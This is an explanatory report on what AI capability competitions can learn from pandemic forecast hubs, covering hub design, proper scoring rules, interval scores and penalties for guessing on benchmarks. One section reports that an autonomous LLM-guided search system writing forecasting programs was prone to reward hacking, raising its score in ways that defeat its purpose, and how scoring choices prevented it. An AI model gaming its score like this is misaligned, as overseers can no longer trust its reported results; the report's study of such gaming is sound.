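# Lessons from pandemic forecasting hubs for AI capability evaluation competitions

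## How forecast hubs and AI capability competitions work

A forecast hub collects predictions of the same quantities from many teams, in one format and on a fixed schedule. Its organisers archive the predictions, score them against later data and publish a combined forecast. Public health agencies in the United States and Europe run hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and other respiratory diseases. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Within about two years, the hub held more than 92 million individual predictions.

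AI developers also compete publicly on tests and leaderboards, which companies and governments treat as evidence of what AI systems can do. The organisers must decide how to score uncertain claims and how to keep the answers from entrants until the test is over. Forecast hub organisers had to settle the same questions, and they left a public record of how their choices worked out.

### One week at the hub

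*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the hub's calendar with a week in October 2020. Teams could submit forecasts from Tuesday 6 October to Monday 12 October. A "1 week ahead" death forecast submitted in that window covered deaths reported between Saturday 10 October and Saturday 17 October. The hub took the true figures from a running count that Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health departments. A quantity defined this exactly, including its dates and source, is called a target.

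A submission was a single table. Each row gave a location, a date, a probability level and a number, called a quantile. At level 0.9, for example, the team gave a 90% chance that the eventual number of deaths would be at or below the quantile. For deaths, the hub used 23 quantiles per location and week, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99, which together describe most of a probability distribution. A team that forecast one to four weeks ahead for the 50 states and the nation therefore submitted 4,692 quantiles for weekly deaths alone.

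The team submitted the table to a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Before the table was added, scripts checked that its dates agreed with each other, that it used the required probability levels, and that it had arrived within two days of the date on the forecast. Nobody rejected a forecast because its numbers looked implausible or its makers lacked credentials. Unaffiliated individuals entered under the same rules as Google and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

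Each team also named one model as its "primary" entry, and the evaluations covered only primary entries. A team with a substantively different second method could submit it as "secondary", and the combined forecast would include it. Small variations on the primary model were used in neither the combined forecast nor the evaluations.

Each accepted file was public and time-stamped. If a team later corrected a bug, the earlier version stayed available, and the team had to state that the corrected forecast used only data available at the original submission. Anyone could therefore confirm that a prediction came before its outcome, which is why Cramer and colleagues describe the hub as a public registration system.

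After the Monday deadline, the organisers combined the eligible teams' forecasts into a single forecast, called the ensemble. For each location, horizon and probability level, they took the median of the submitted values. The ensemble went through the same automatic checks as any other entry. CDC then posted it on its website, and the agency's director occasionally used the forecasts in public briefings.

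Evaluators could score the forecasts only after the Johns Hopkins totals for 17 October came in. They subtracted the previous Saturday's cumulative count from the new one to get the week's deaths, then compared every team's quantiles with that number. Their main measure was the weighted interval score (WIS), a penalty that grows when a forecast's ranges are wide and when the outcome falls outside them. Health departments sometimes revised their counts substantially afterwards, so the hub kept dated versions of both the forecasts and the truth data.

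### The basic terms in one forecast

The hub still runs and now forecasts hospital admissions and emergency department visits. In mid-October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave a median forecast of about 3,600 new COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% range of 2,500 to 5,800.

That range is a 95% prediction interval, meaning the forecast gives a 95% chance that the eventual count will fall inside it. Checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, takes many forecasts. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 95 out of a hundred such intervals for different states and weeks should contain the outcome. If only 70 do, the coverage is 70% and the forecaster was overconfident.

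A baseline is a simple forecast that entrants should beat. The hub's organisers built one in 2020 that carries the latest reported figure forward and sets its uncertainty from the size of past weekly changes. Here it would centre on 3,800, the number of admissions reported so far for the week ending 10 October. A team that predicts 3,600 improves on the baseline only if its departures from the previous week's figure make its forecasts more accurate over time.

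Twelve modelling groups supplied the 13 eligible forecasts of admissions for that week's ensemble. CDC's *Behind the Model* confirms that the hub still combines forecasts by taking their median, which limits the effect of a single extreme forecast. Suppose three teams put their central estimates at 3,100, 3,600 and 5,000. If the highest team had typed 50,000 by mistake, the median would stay at 3,600, while the average would rise from 3,900 to 18,900.

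A well-calibrated interval can still be too wide to be useful for planning. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) gave the influenza ensemble's likely range for the last week of February as 4,100 to 24,000 hospital admissions. The top of that range is nearly six times the bottom. The headline also gives no percentage for "likely", so readers need the archived quantiles to check calibration.

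### From a prize contest to standing hubs

Before hubs existed, infectious disease forecasts were nearly impossible to compare. According to Hubverse, which supplies shared software for hubs, most forecasts in the early 2010s appeared months or years after the events they covered. Forecasters predicted different quantities, such as weekly incidence or the time of the peak, and measured error in different ways.

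CDC began with a contest, the Predict the Influenza Season Challenge, which it announced in November 2013. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016) describe its design and outcome in *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014…*. Contestants had to submit nine forecasts, one every two weeks, of when the season would start and peak, how high the peak would be and how long the season would last. They also had to use digital data, such as Twitter posts or internet searches. Sixteen individuals or teams registered, and nine submitted everything required.

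Three judges, two from CDC and one from a university that was not competing, marked the entries out of 100. Entries could earn up to 65 points for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, 25 for the strength of the methodology and 10 for geographic scope, plus up to 50 bonus points for regional forecasts. A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within one week, or one percent, of the real value. A team from Columbia University won the $75,000 prize. Much of the scoring depended on the judges' opinion, and the accuracy criterion did not factor in how confident a team had been. The later hubs replaced the panel with a formula and required every team to state its uncertainty as quantiles.

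The contest became an annual exercise called FluSight. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, teams in later seasons submitted new forecasts every week, covering the short-term course of flu-like illness as well as the season's timing and intensity. The COVID-19 hub grew out of this work and added the quantile format and the automatic checks, which FluSight's organisers then adopted. By then FluSight had also switched from forecasting flu-like illness to forecasting hospital admissions. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyses six seasons of the earlier forecasts, up to 2019–20, and four of the later ones, from 2021–22 onwards.

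FluSight has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when little influenza circulated. For the latest season, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) counts 34 teams and 53 models, with submissions from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026. CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now coordinates the COVID-19 hub. A third US hub covers respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and ACCIDDA, a US centre for infectious disease modelling, displays that hub's ensemble beside those of the other two. In Europe, ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, opened a COVID-19 hub in March 2021. In November 2023 it expanded the hub into RespiCast, which also covers flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections.

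### The two large evaluations

Two studies of the US COVID-19 hub provide much of the evidence on how open, scored forecasting works in practice. Both were prospective, meaning that researchers scored forecasts teams had submitted before the outcomes occurred.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, in 55 locations: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the United States as a whole. To qualify, a model had to supply all 23 quantiles at horizons of one to four weeks, for at least 25 locations, in at least 60% of the weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, including the hub's own baseline and ensemble. An average of about 41 models a week submitted death forecasts during the first ten months of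 2021, so the results describe the teams that submitted regularly.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) did the same for reported cases over 73 weeks, from July 2020 to December 2021. Of almost 15 million forecasts from 67 teams, about 9.7 million met the paper's criteria. About 97% of those were for individual counties, of which the United States has more than 3,100. To keep the volume manageable, the hub asked for seven quantiles per case forecast instead of 23. The 9.7 million forecasts are far from independent tests, because a model tends to err at the same time in counties hit by the same wave.

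Deaths and cases also differ as forecasting targets. Forecasters can use a rise in reported cases to anticipate a rise in deaths, but traditional surveillance gives them no clear early signal of a rise in cases. Anyone applying hub results to another field has to ask whether its targets are more like deaths or cases.

Both studies can rank models but provide little evidence about why one did better than another. The hub stored no model code, and the compulsory description of methods was under 200 characters long. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not explain the success of one of their strongest entrants, which combined three machine learning models using weights that its makers chose by hand each week. Requiring so little documentation probably helped to attract dozens of teams, but it made their results harder to explain.

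### Four kinds of AI competition

The most familiar AI contest is a test with hidden answers. The organiser keeps the questions or their answers unpublished, tests each model and reports the share of questions it gets right. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, works this way for most of its problems. The answers exist before any model attempts the questions, so the test relies on secrecy. If the questions or answers get into a model's training data (known as contamination), a high score may reflect memorisation.

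Preference leaderboards have no answer key. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings. The ratings therefore measure visitors' preferences, which are related but not identical to correctness.

In other contests, AI systems forecast real events. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, none of which has a known answer when a system submits its probabilities. Some come from prediction markets, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, and others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics or share prices. In the original paper, expert human forecasters beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that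 several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

The rules on what entrants may use affect what such a ranking measures. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard allows tools, extra context, further training and combinations of models. In one comparison, the forecasting platform Metaculus instead ranked 65 bots that all used the same prompt. The prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do are together called elicitation. A tournament that lets entrants choose their own elicitation compares whole systems, while one that gives every bot the same prompt comes closer to comparing the underlying models.

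Some surveys ask people to forecast AI test scores. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to a general audience, asks respondents to predict the best results that models will reach on named benchmarks by the end of the year, then checks their predictions.

Forecasts of AI capability can take the same form as a hub submission. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and estimated that language models would draw level with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. This was the organisers' extrapolation, not a survey, but it has a central estimate and an interval that anyone can check. Its weakness is that "level" could mean equal average scores or a gap too small to distinguish from chance, and the two may occur on different dates. A hub would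 have fixed the definition before collecting any forecasts.

### Predicting an outcome and being the outcome

Teams in a forecast hub all predict the same external quantity, such as deaths in Ohio next week, and building a better model does not change it. Cramer, Ray and colleagues note that a published forecast can alter behaviour and therefore the epidemic, but entrants still influence the outcome far less than in a benchmark, which measures the entrants themselves. In a benchmark, the true value changes when a developer improves a model or uses more computing power on the test.

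This limits which hub methods capability competitions can borrow. When thirty teams forecast the same quantity for Ohio, the median of their forecasts is also an estimate of that quantity. But when thirty models take a mathematics test, each score measures a different model, so the median doesn't estimate any particular model's ability. A bare score also can't be well or badly calibrated, because it doesn't include a probability. ForecastBench also tests its entrants, but it does so by having them predict outside events, so hub methods apply to it almost unchanged.

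One way AI competitions in general can use hub experience is to adopt rules that suit any scored contest. A fixed deadline, a public time-stamped archive, a single designated entry per team and a simple baseline would all make sense for a mathematics benchmark or a preference leaderboard.

Organisers could also use the hub method to forecast an AI model's test result, with forecasters in place of the hub's teams and the model in place of the epidemic. A target might be the percentage of 300 unpublished tasks that a named model solves on a named date, with specified tools and a specified computing budget. Each forecaster would submit quantiles for that percentage before the test. The organisers would publish a combined forecast, run the model and score every forecast against the result, including a baseline that repeats the previous model's score.

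## Scoring rules and the reports they reward

A competition that collects probabilities needs a formula for scoring each forecast against its outcome. Entrants who want a good score will look for the forecast that the formula favours, which may not be the one they believe. CDC's influenza forecasters competed for several seasons under a formula that could reward them for reporting something other than their beliefs. Most AI benchmarks have a related problem, because a model that guesses scores better than an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know".

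### Honest reports and the log score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, describes a forecaster who believes one distribution, F, but can submit another, G. Under a proper rule, no G has a higher expected score than F when F is true. Submitting something other than one's belief to gain points is called hedging.

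Suppose a forecaster thinks a new model has a 70% chance of passing a test, and a simple rule scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest report of 70% scores 0.7 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.58. A report of 100% scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.70, so the rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence.

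The log score uses the logarithm of that probability instead:

log score = log(p_y), where p_y is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome y.

Higher logarithmic scores are better, and the maximum is 0. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and reports 70%, has an expected score of −0.611. Reporting 90% lowers it to −0.765, and reporting 50% lowers it to −0.693. Reporting 100% lowers it to minus infinity, since there is a 30% chance that the event will not happen, an outcome the report gave zero probability.

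One mistaken zero would therefore ruin a team's average for the season. FluSight dealt with this by treating any score below −10 as −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that such a floor makes the score improper. An outcome given one chance in 100,000 would score −11.5 if it occurred, which the floor raises to −10. Giving it no chance would also score −10, and would free a little probability to use on other outcomes. This gain is tiny, but another change FluSight had made to the log score offered much larger ones.

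### FluSight's credit for near misses

FluSight teams assigned probabilities to bins. For levels of flu-like illness, measured as a share of outpatient visits, each bin was 0.1 percentage points wide. For the start and peak of the season, each bin was a week. Until the 2018–19 season, CDC used a "multibin" log score, which added the probability in neighbouring bins to the probability in the correct one:

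multibin log score = log(p_{y−d} + … + p_y + … + p_{y+d})

The tolerance d was five bins on either side for illness levels and one week on either side for timing.

Bracher's simplest example shows how this affected incentives. A forecaster is sure that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and gives each week a probability of one-third. If the peak comes in week 4, an honest report scores log(1), or 0, because all three weeks count. If it comes in week 3, only weeks 2 to 4 count, and they hold two-thirds of the probability, so the score is log(2/3), or −0.405. A peak in week 5 gives the same score, so the expected score is −0.270.

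A forecaster who instead claims to be certain of week 4 always scores 0, because week 4 is within the tolerance whichever of the three weeks turns out to be the peak. This false claim matches the honest report in one case and beats it in the other two. Under the ordinary log score, the honest report would earn −1.099 in every case, while the false claim would earn minus infinity in two cases out of three.

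The report with the highest expected score could even give no probability to the week the forecaster thought most likely. In another example, a forecaster believes the peak has a one-third chance of falling in week 4 and a one-sixth chance of falling in each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. Reporting those beliefs gives an expected score of −0.637, but putting half the probability on week 3 and half on week 5 raises it to −0.462, the highest possible. A forecaster who is 60% sure of week 2, with the rest spread over the following weeks, would get the highest expected score by claiming to be about 91% sure of week 3. A health department reading that forecast would expect the peak a week later than the forecaster does.

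Bracher attributes these results to the way the multibin score blurs forecasts. Apart from a constant, it equals the ordinary log score of a forecast in which each bin has shared its probability equally with its neighbours. Because the ordinary log score is proper, forecasters get the best expected score when this blurred forecast matches their belief, so they have to submit a forecast sharper than their belief.

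To test whether this mattered in practice, Bracher took the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest teams, had submitted in 2016–17. Treating each forecast as the team's true belief, Bracher calculated the report with the best expected multibin score, then scored both versions against what happened. The altered forecasts contained no new information about influenza, but the average score for forecasts one week ahead improved from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to the typical credit rising from about 74% to 83% probability. Scores improved for all seven targets, though only from −0.62 to −0.59 for the height of the peak. Many of the altered illness forecasts consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them, which would be hard for a health official to use. The test covered one team in one season, so it doesn't show how much hedging could have changed the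 rankings.

The organisers defended the multibin score in *Reply to Bracher* (2019), where Reich, Osthus and colleagues, including two CDC scientists, argued for scores that health officials can interpret. The organisers had described the score as measuring "accuracy of practical significance". For example, someone scheduling hospital staff may not care whether the peak comes in week 4 or week 5. Giving credit for near misses also made scores less sensitive to later corrections in the surveillance data.

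Those are good reasons to publish a measure of near misses, but they don't require organisers to rank entrants by it. Bracher suggested scoring with a proper rule and reporting easier measures alongside it. CDC stopped using the multibin score after 2018–19, and *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to the exchange between Bracher and the organisers.

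Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But forecasters routinely try many settings on past seasons and keep whichever scores best. If they do this with an improper score, they will unknowingly select forecasts that are too sharp. At least one FluSight team chose the weights in its combined forecast using the single-bin log score, partly because that score is proper, even though FluSight used the multibin version (*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*).

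### The weighted interval score

The COVID-19 hub's organisers couldn't easily reuse FluSight's bins because counts differed enormously between places and changed quickly, and nobody had years of past data from which to choose bin widths. They asked for quantiles instead, but the log score needs the probability of the exact outcome, which a set of quantiles doesn't supply.

Bracher and colleagues set out the replacement. It begins with the score for a single prediction interval running from l to u. If the interval is meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, its score is:

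IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the error of the median, m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_αk] ÷ (K + ½)

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better, and the score is in the same units as the outcome. If a forecaster gives only a single number, the WIS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

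Two hypothetical entrants forecast the percentage of unpublished tasks that a new AI model will solve, and both give a median of 60. The narrow entrant gives a 50% interval of 50–70 and a 95% interval of 35–80. The wide entrant gives 45–75 and 20–95.

Suppose the model solves 82%. Both entrants' medians are off by 22 points, which contributes 11 to each sum after multiplying by the weight of 0.5. The narrow entrant's 50% interval is 20 points wide and misses by 12. With α at 0.5, each point of the miss counts four times, so the interval score is 20 + 48 = 68, and multiplying by the weight of 0.25 gives 17. The 95% interval is 45 points wide and misses by 2, but each point of that miss counts 40 times. Its score is 45 + 80 = 125, and multiplying by the weight of 0.025 gives 3.125. The three parts add up to 31.125, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 12.45.

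| Entrant and outcome | From the median | From the 50% interval | From the 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, outcome 82 | 11 | 17 | 3.125 | 12.45 |
| Wide, outcome 82 | 11 | 14.5 | 1.875 | 10.95 |
| Narrow, outcome 62 | 1 | 5 | 1.125 | 2.85 |
| Wide, outcome 62 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.875 | 4.15 |

The entrant with the wider forecast wins by 1.50 if the result is 82, and the one with the narrower forecast wins by 1.30 if it is 62. A third entrant who wrote only "60" would score 22 and 2, respectively. A single number does best when it happens to be nearly right, so organisers need many outcomes to judge how well entrants state their uncertainty.

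With these weights, entrants get the best expected score by reporting the intervals they believe. Suppose an entrant is deciding whether to raise the top of a 95% interval by one point. Before the final division, the extra width always adds 0.025 to the penalty. If the outcome lies above the interval, the miss is one point smaller, which takes 40 × 0.025 = 1 off the penalty. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the entrant sees more than a 2.5% chance of a higher outcome. The best place to stop is where exactly 2.5% remains above, which is the top of the 95% interval the entrant believes. The same reasoning fixes the ends of the 50% interval, where an extra point of width adds 0.25 and the entrant should leave a 25% chance on each side.

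Organisers can also split the WIS into penalties for width, for forecasting too low and for forecasting too high. If the outcome is 82, the narrow entrant's 12.45 points consist of 2.45 for width and 10 for forecasting too low. The wide entrant gets 3.75 for width and 7.20 for forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues used this breakdown to compare two FluSight models from 2016–17. The models' intervals were of similar width, but one model had an average WIS of 0.35 percentage points and the other 0.25, because the first model's intervals missed more often or by more. A team can use the breakdown to decide whether to widen its intervals or correct a tendency to forecast too high or too low.

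Two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues give the example of two forecasts of hospital bed need, one centred on about 60 and the other on about 80 with less spread. The actual need is 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better) because its wider spread puts a little more probability at 190. The second gets a better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

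Distance from the outcome seems the better guide when the target is a benchmark percentage, since a forecast of 75% is more useful than one of 60% if the model reaches 82%. A yes-or-no target, such as whether a model can complete a dangerous task without help, has no such distance to measure. If organisers mainly fear a confident "no" that proves wrong, the log score's severe penalty for that error is an advantage. Bracher and colleagues likewise suggest the log score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast has very serious consequences.

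### Scoring on a log scale

The weighted interval score (WIS) measures errors in the units of the target, so places with large counts dominate the average. A forecast of 100 cases when 200 occur is off by 100, while a forecast of 10,000 when 20,000 occur is off by 10,000, although both are half the true figure.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends also calculating the WIS on the logarithms of the forecasts and the outcome. This differs from the log score, which takes the logarithm of a probability. On the log scale, both of these errors are 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

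Scoring raw counts also penalizes a team less for underestimating growth than for overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000, and one team predicted no change while another predicted 4,000. In raw counts, the errors are 1,000 and 2,000, so the team that missed the growth entirely scores better. On the log scale, the errors are equal because both forecasts were off by a factor of two. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so the log-scale error corresponds to the error in the growth rate.

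Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 hub on a logarithmic scale, using forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022. They added 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same for a single country and week, but changed considerably when scores were averaged over many countries and weeks. The log scale penalized teams less for failing to see that a peak had passed and more for missing an upswing while numbers were still low. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both the original and log scales.

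The rescoring also evened out the influence of different targets. On the log scale, the expected scores for case forecasts of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of only about two. On raw counts, the relationship that Bosse and colleagues estimated for forecasts two weeks ahead implies a factor of roughly 3,000. Scoring on raw counts may be appropriate for finding the models that help most when hospitals are full, but it is less suitable for finding models that give early warning.

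A score stays proper if organisers transform the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, using a rule that doesn't depend on either. Taking the logarithm of the weighted interval score (WIS) after scoring makes it improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this gave overconfident models the best scores. Dividing a model's average score by a baseline's, as in the relative WIS, technically also breaks propriety, but they describe that practice as established and largely unproblematic.

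A team's results from before and after the change of scale also don't form one continuous series. Hines and colleagues evaluated FluSight's earlier seasons with a version of the log score and the later ones with a log-scale relative WIS.

For AI capability estimates, a log scale suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as the computing power used in training. It works less well for the percentage of tasks solved. A rise from 2% to 4% would count as much as one from 40% to 80%, while a rise from 96% to 98% would count for very little, even though it halves the failures. Organisers could instead use log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. On that scale, the rises from 2% to 4% and from 96% to 98% are equal. Organisers would have to announce their choice of scale before entries open, since it affects who wins.

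### When an AI system does the tuning

Bracher's warning about unintended gaming applies more strongly when software tries out the models. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes forecasting programs, scores them on data and uses the results to write better ones. The system produced models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and its forecasts later competed in the live US hubs.

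Such a system is prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that defeat its purpose. Martinson and colleagues tested this on past data by varying parts of the system and comparing the programs it produced. They found that optimising distance on a log scale prevented reward hacking. A separate automated judge checked that programs meant to follow a scientific theory did so.

The analysis by Bosse and colleagues suggests a likely reason for the first finding. When forecasts are scored on raw counts, most of the average error comes from a few large states and epidemic peaks. A search could lower the average by fitting those few cases closely, even if it fits the rest poorly. On the log scale, a program has to forecast well in many places to get a good average.

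If that explanation is right, a proper score alone is not enough protection. A proper score, such as raw-count WIS, gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs about a given target, but it does not limit how unevenly targets count towards the total. Organisers who expect entrants to use automated search should therefore check which targets dominate the average before they publish the formula. Google Research (2026) shows its system's live forecasts ranked by log-scale WIS, the scale that had worked in development.

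### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

Most AI benchmarks require an answer rather than a probability. They typically give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, because an answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero. They argue that this helps explain why language models keep producing confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations.

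Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 60 questions out of 100, and each has a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all of them and has an expected score of 70, with 30 wrong answers. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put the second model ten points ahead on average, even though it can't reliably answer any more questions than the first.

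Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The ten included the science test GPQA, the software-repair test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies against a rubric, but even that rubric might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

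The problem has affected comparisons between real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

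Unlike FluSight's multibin score, accuracy-only grading doesn't encourage a model to give an answer other than its best guess, but it doesn't record how confident the model was in that guess. Developers can still train models to guess without meaning to, just as forecasters could end up with overly sharp forecasts. Kalai and colleagues note that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, model designs and training methods, so the scoring rule influences the model long before the final test.

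### Stating the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself and instructing the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p > t.

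The penalty is therefore 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the 2026 paper.) At a threshold of 75%, each of the 25% guesses in the earlier example has an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2. The guessing model's 40 guesses have a combined expected score of −80, so its expected total is −20. The model that abstains still scores 60.

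Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that mainstream benchmarks should state the penalty in the prompt, since specialised hallucination tests rarely influence leaderboards. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to it, and the ranking partly reflects which models' default caution happens to suit the penalty the organisers chose.

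Their 2026 paper tests the proposal on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first normally and then with a safeguard in which it wrote two independent answers, checked whether they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy score, so a developer looking only at that score would have rejected it.

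With the scoring rule stated in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At zero penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Benchmarks that subtract for wrong answers

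AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores models by their percentage of correct answers minus their percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining doesn't change the score, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

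Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68%, but ranks third, with a net score of 46. The published figures imply that Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Gemini got about 59% right and about 5% wrong.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers matters as much as its presence. With no penalty, Claude would lead by about nine points. With AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point, Gemini leads by eight. If the penalty were three points and the answers stayed the same, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2. Models told about the higher penalty might answer differently, so those last figures only show how sensitive the ranking is to the formula. The most accurate model also missed first place in an earlier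 edition of the rankings. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, but its net score of 20 put it third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33.

Artificial Analysis applies a harsher rule to longer work. In its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of 120 private tasks, a document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. The penalty makes sense because an invented fact can make an otherwise good legal document unusable. But a model that invents one material fact gets the same mark as a model that fails the task completely, so the final score doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding.

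### Separating the answer from the decision to give it

A stated penalty helps only if models act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty for mistakes increased. Their average scores fell below zero, especially on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the models to use their own confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

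Models can also abstain too much. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%. In other research it reviews, an instruction to abstain affected behaviour more than the size of the penalty did, and adding an "Unknown" option made models abstain more on true-or-false questions.

The wording of the instruction can greatly affect how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Anyone who tested Gemma with only the original wording could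 have mistaken the effect of a poor prompt for extreme overconfidence.

Organisers can avoid much of this by asking for an answer and a confidence level, then applying the thresholds themselves. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that applying a threshold to models' stated confidence afterwards improved scores in the penalty experiment. This separates a model's knowledge from its ability to follow an instruction about risk. If the aim is to test how a deployed assistant behaves, though, organisers should let the model decide whether to answer, because that decision is part of the behaviour being tested.

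Organisers who ask models for their confidence can also use a fully proper score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the threshold rule, in which a correct answer at threshold τ earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and abstaining earns nothing. Suppose a model reports confidence q, and the organisers count it as answering at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the model earns q − q²/2 if it is right and loses q²/2 if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is p, its expected score is pq − q²/2, which is highest when q equals p.

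A model with a 25% chance of being right would average about 0.03 points if it reported 25% and −0.18 if it reported 90%. It can still answer every question without losing points on average, as long as it reports its confidence honestly, even when it is guessing. The rule is equivalent to the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with an added reward for correct answers. It rewards honest reports of confidence, but a model that misjudges its chances will still report the wrong number.

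## Comparing entrants who faced different tasks

A scoring rule gives a score to one forecast at a time, so organisers have to average many scores to rank entrants. These averages are only comparable if the entrants forecast the same things. Entrants rarely do so in voluntary competitions, because teams join late, miss weeks or cover only some places.

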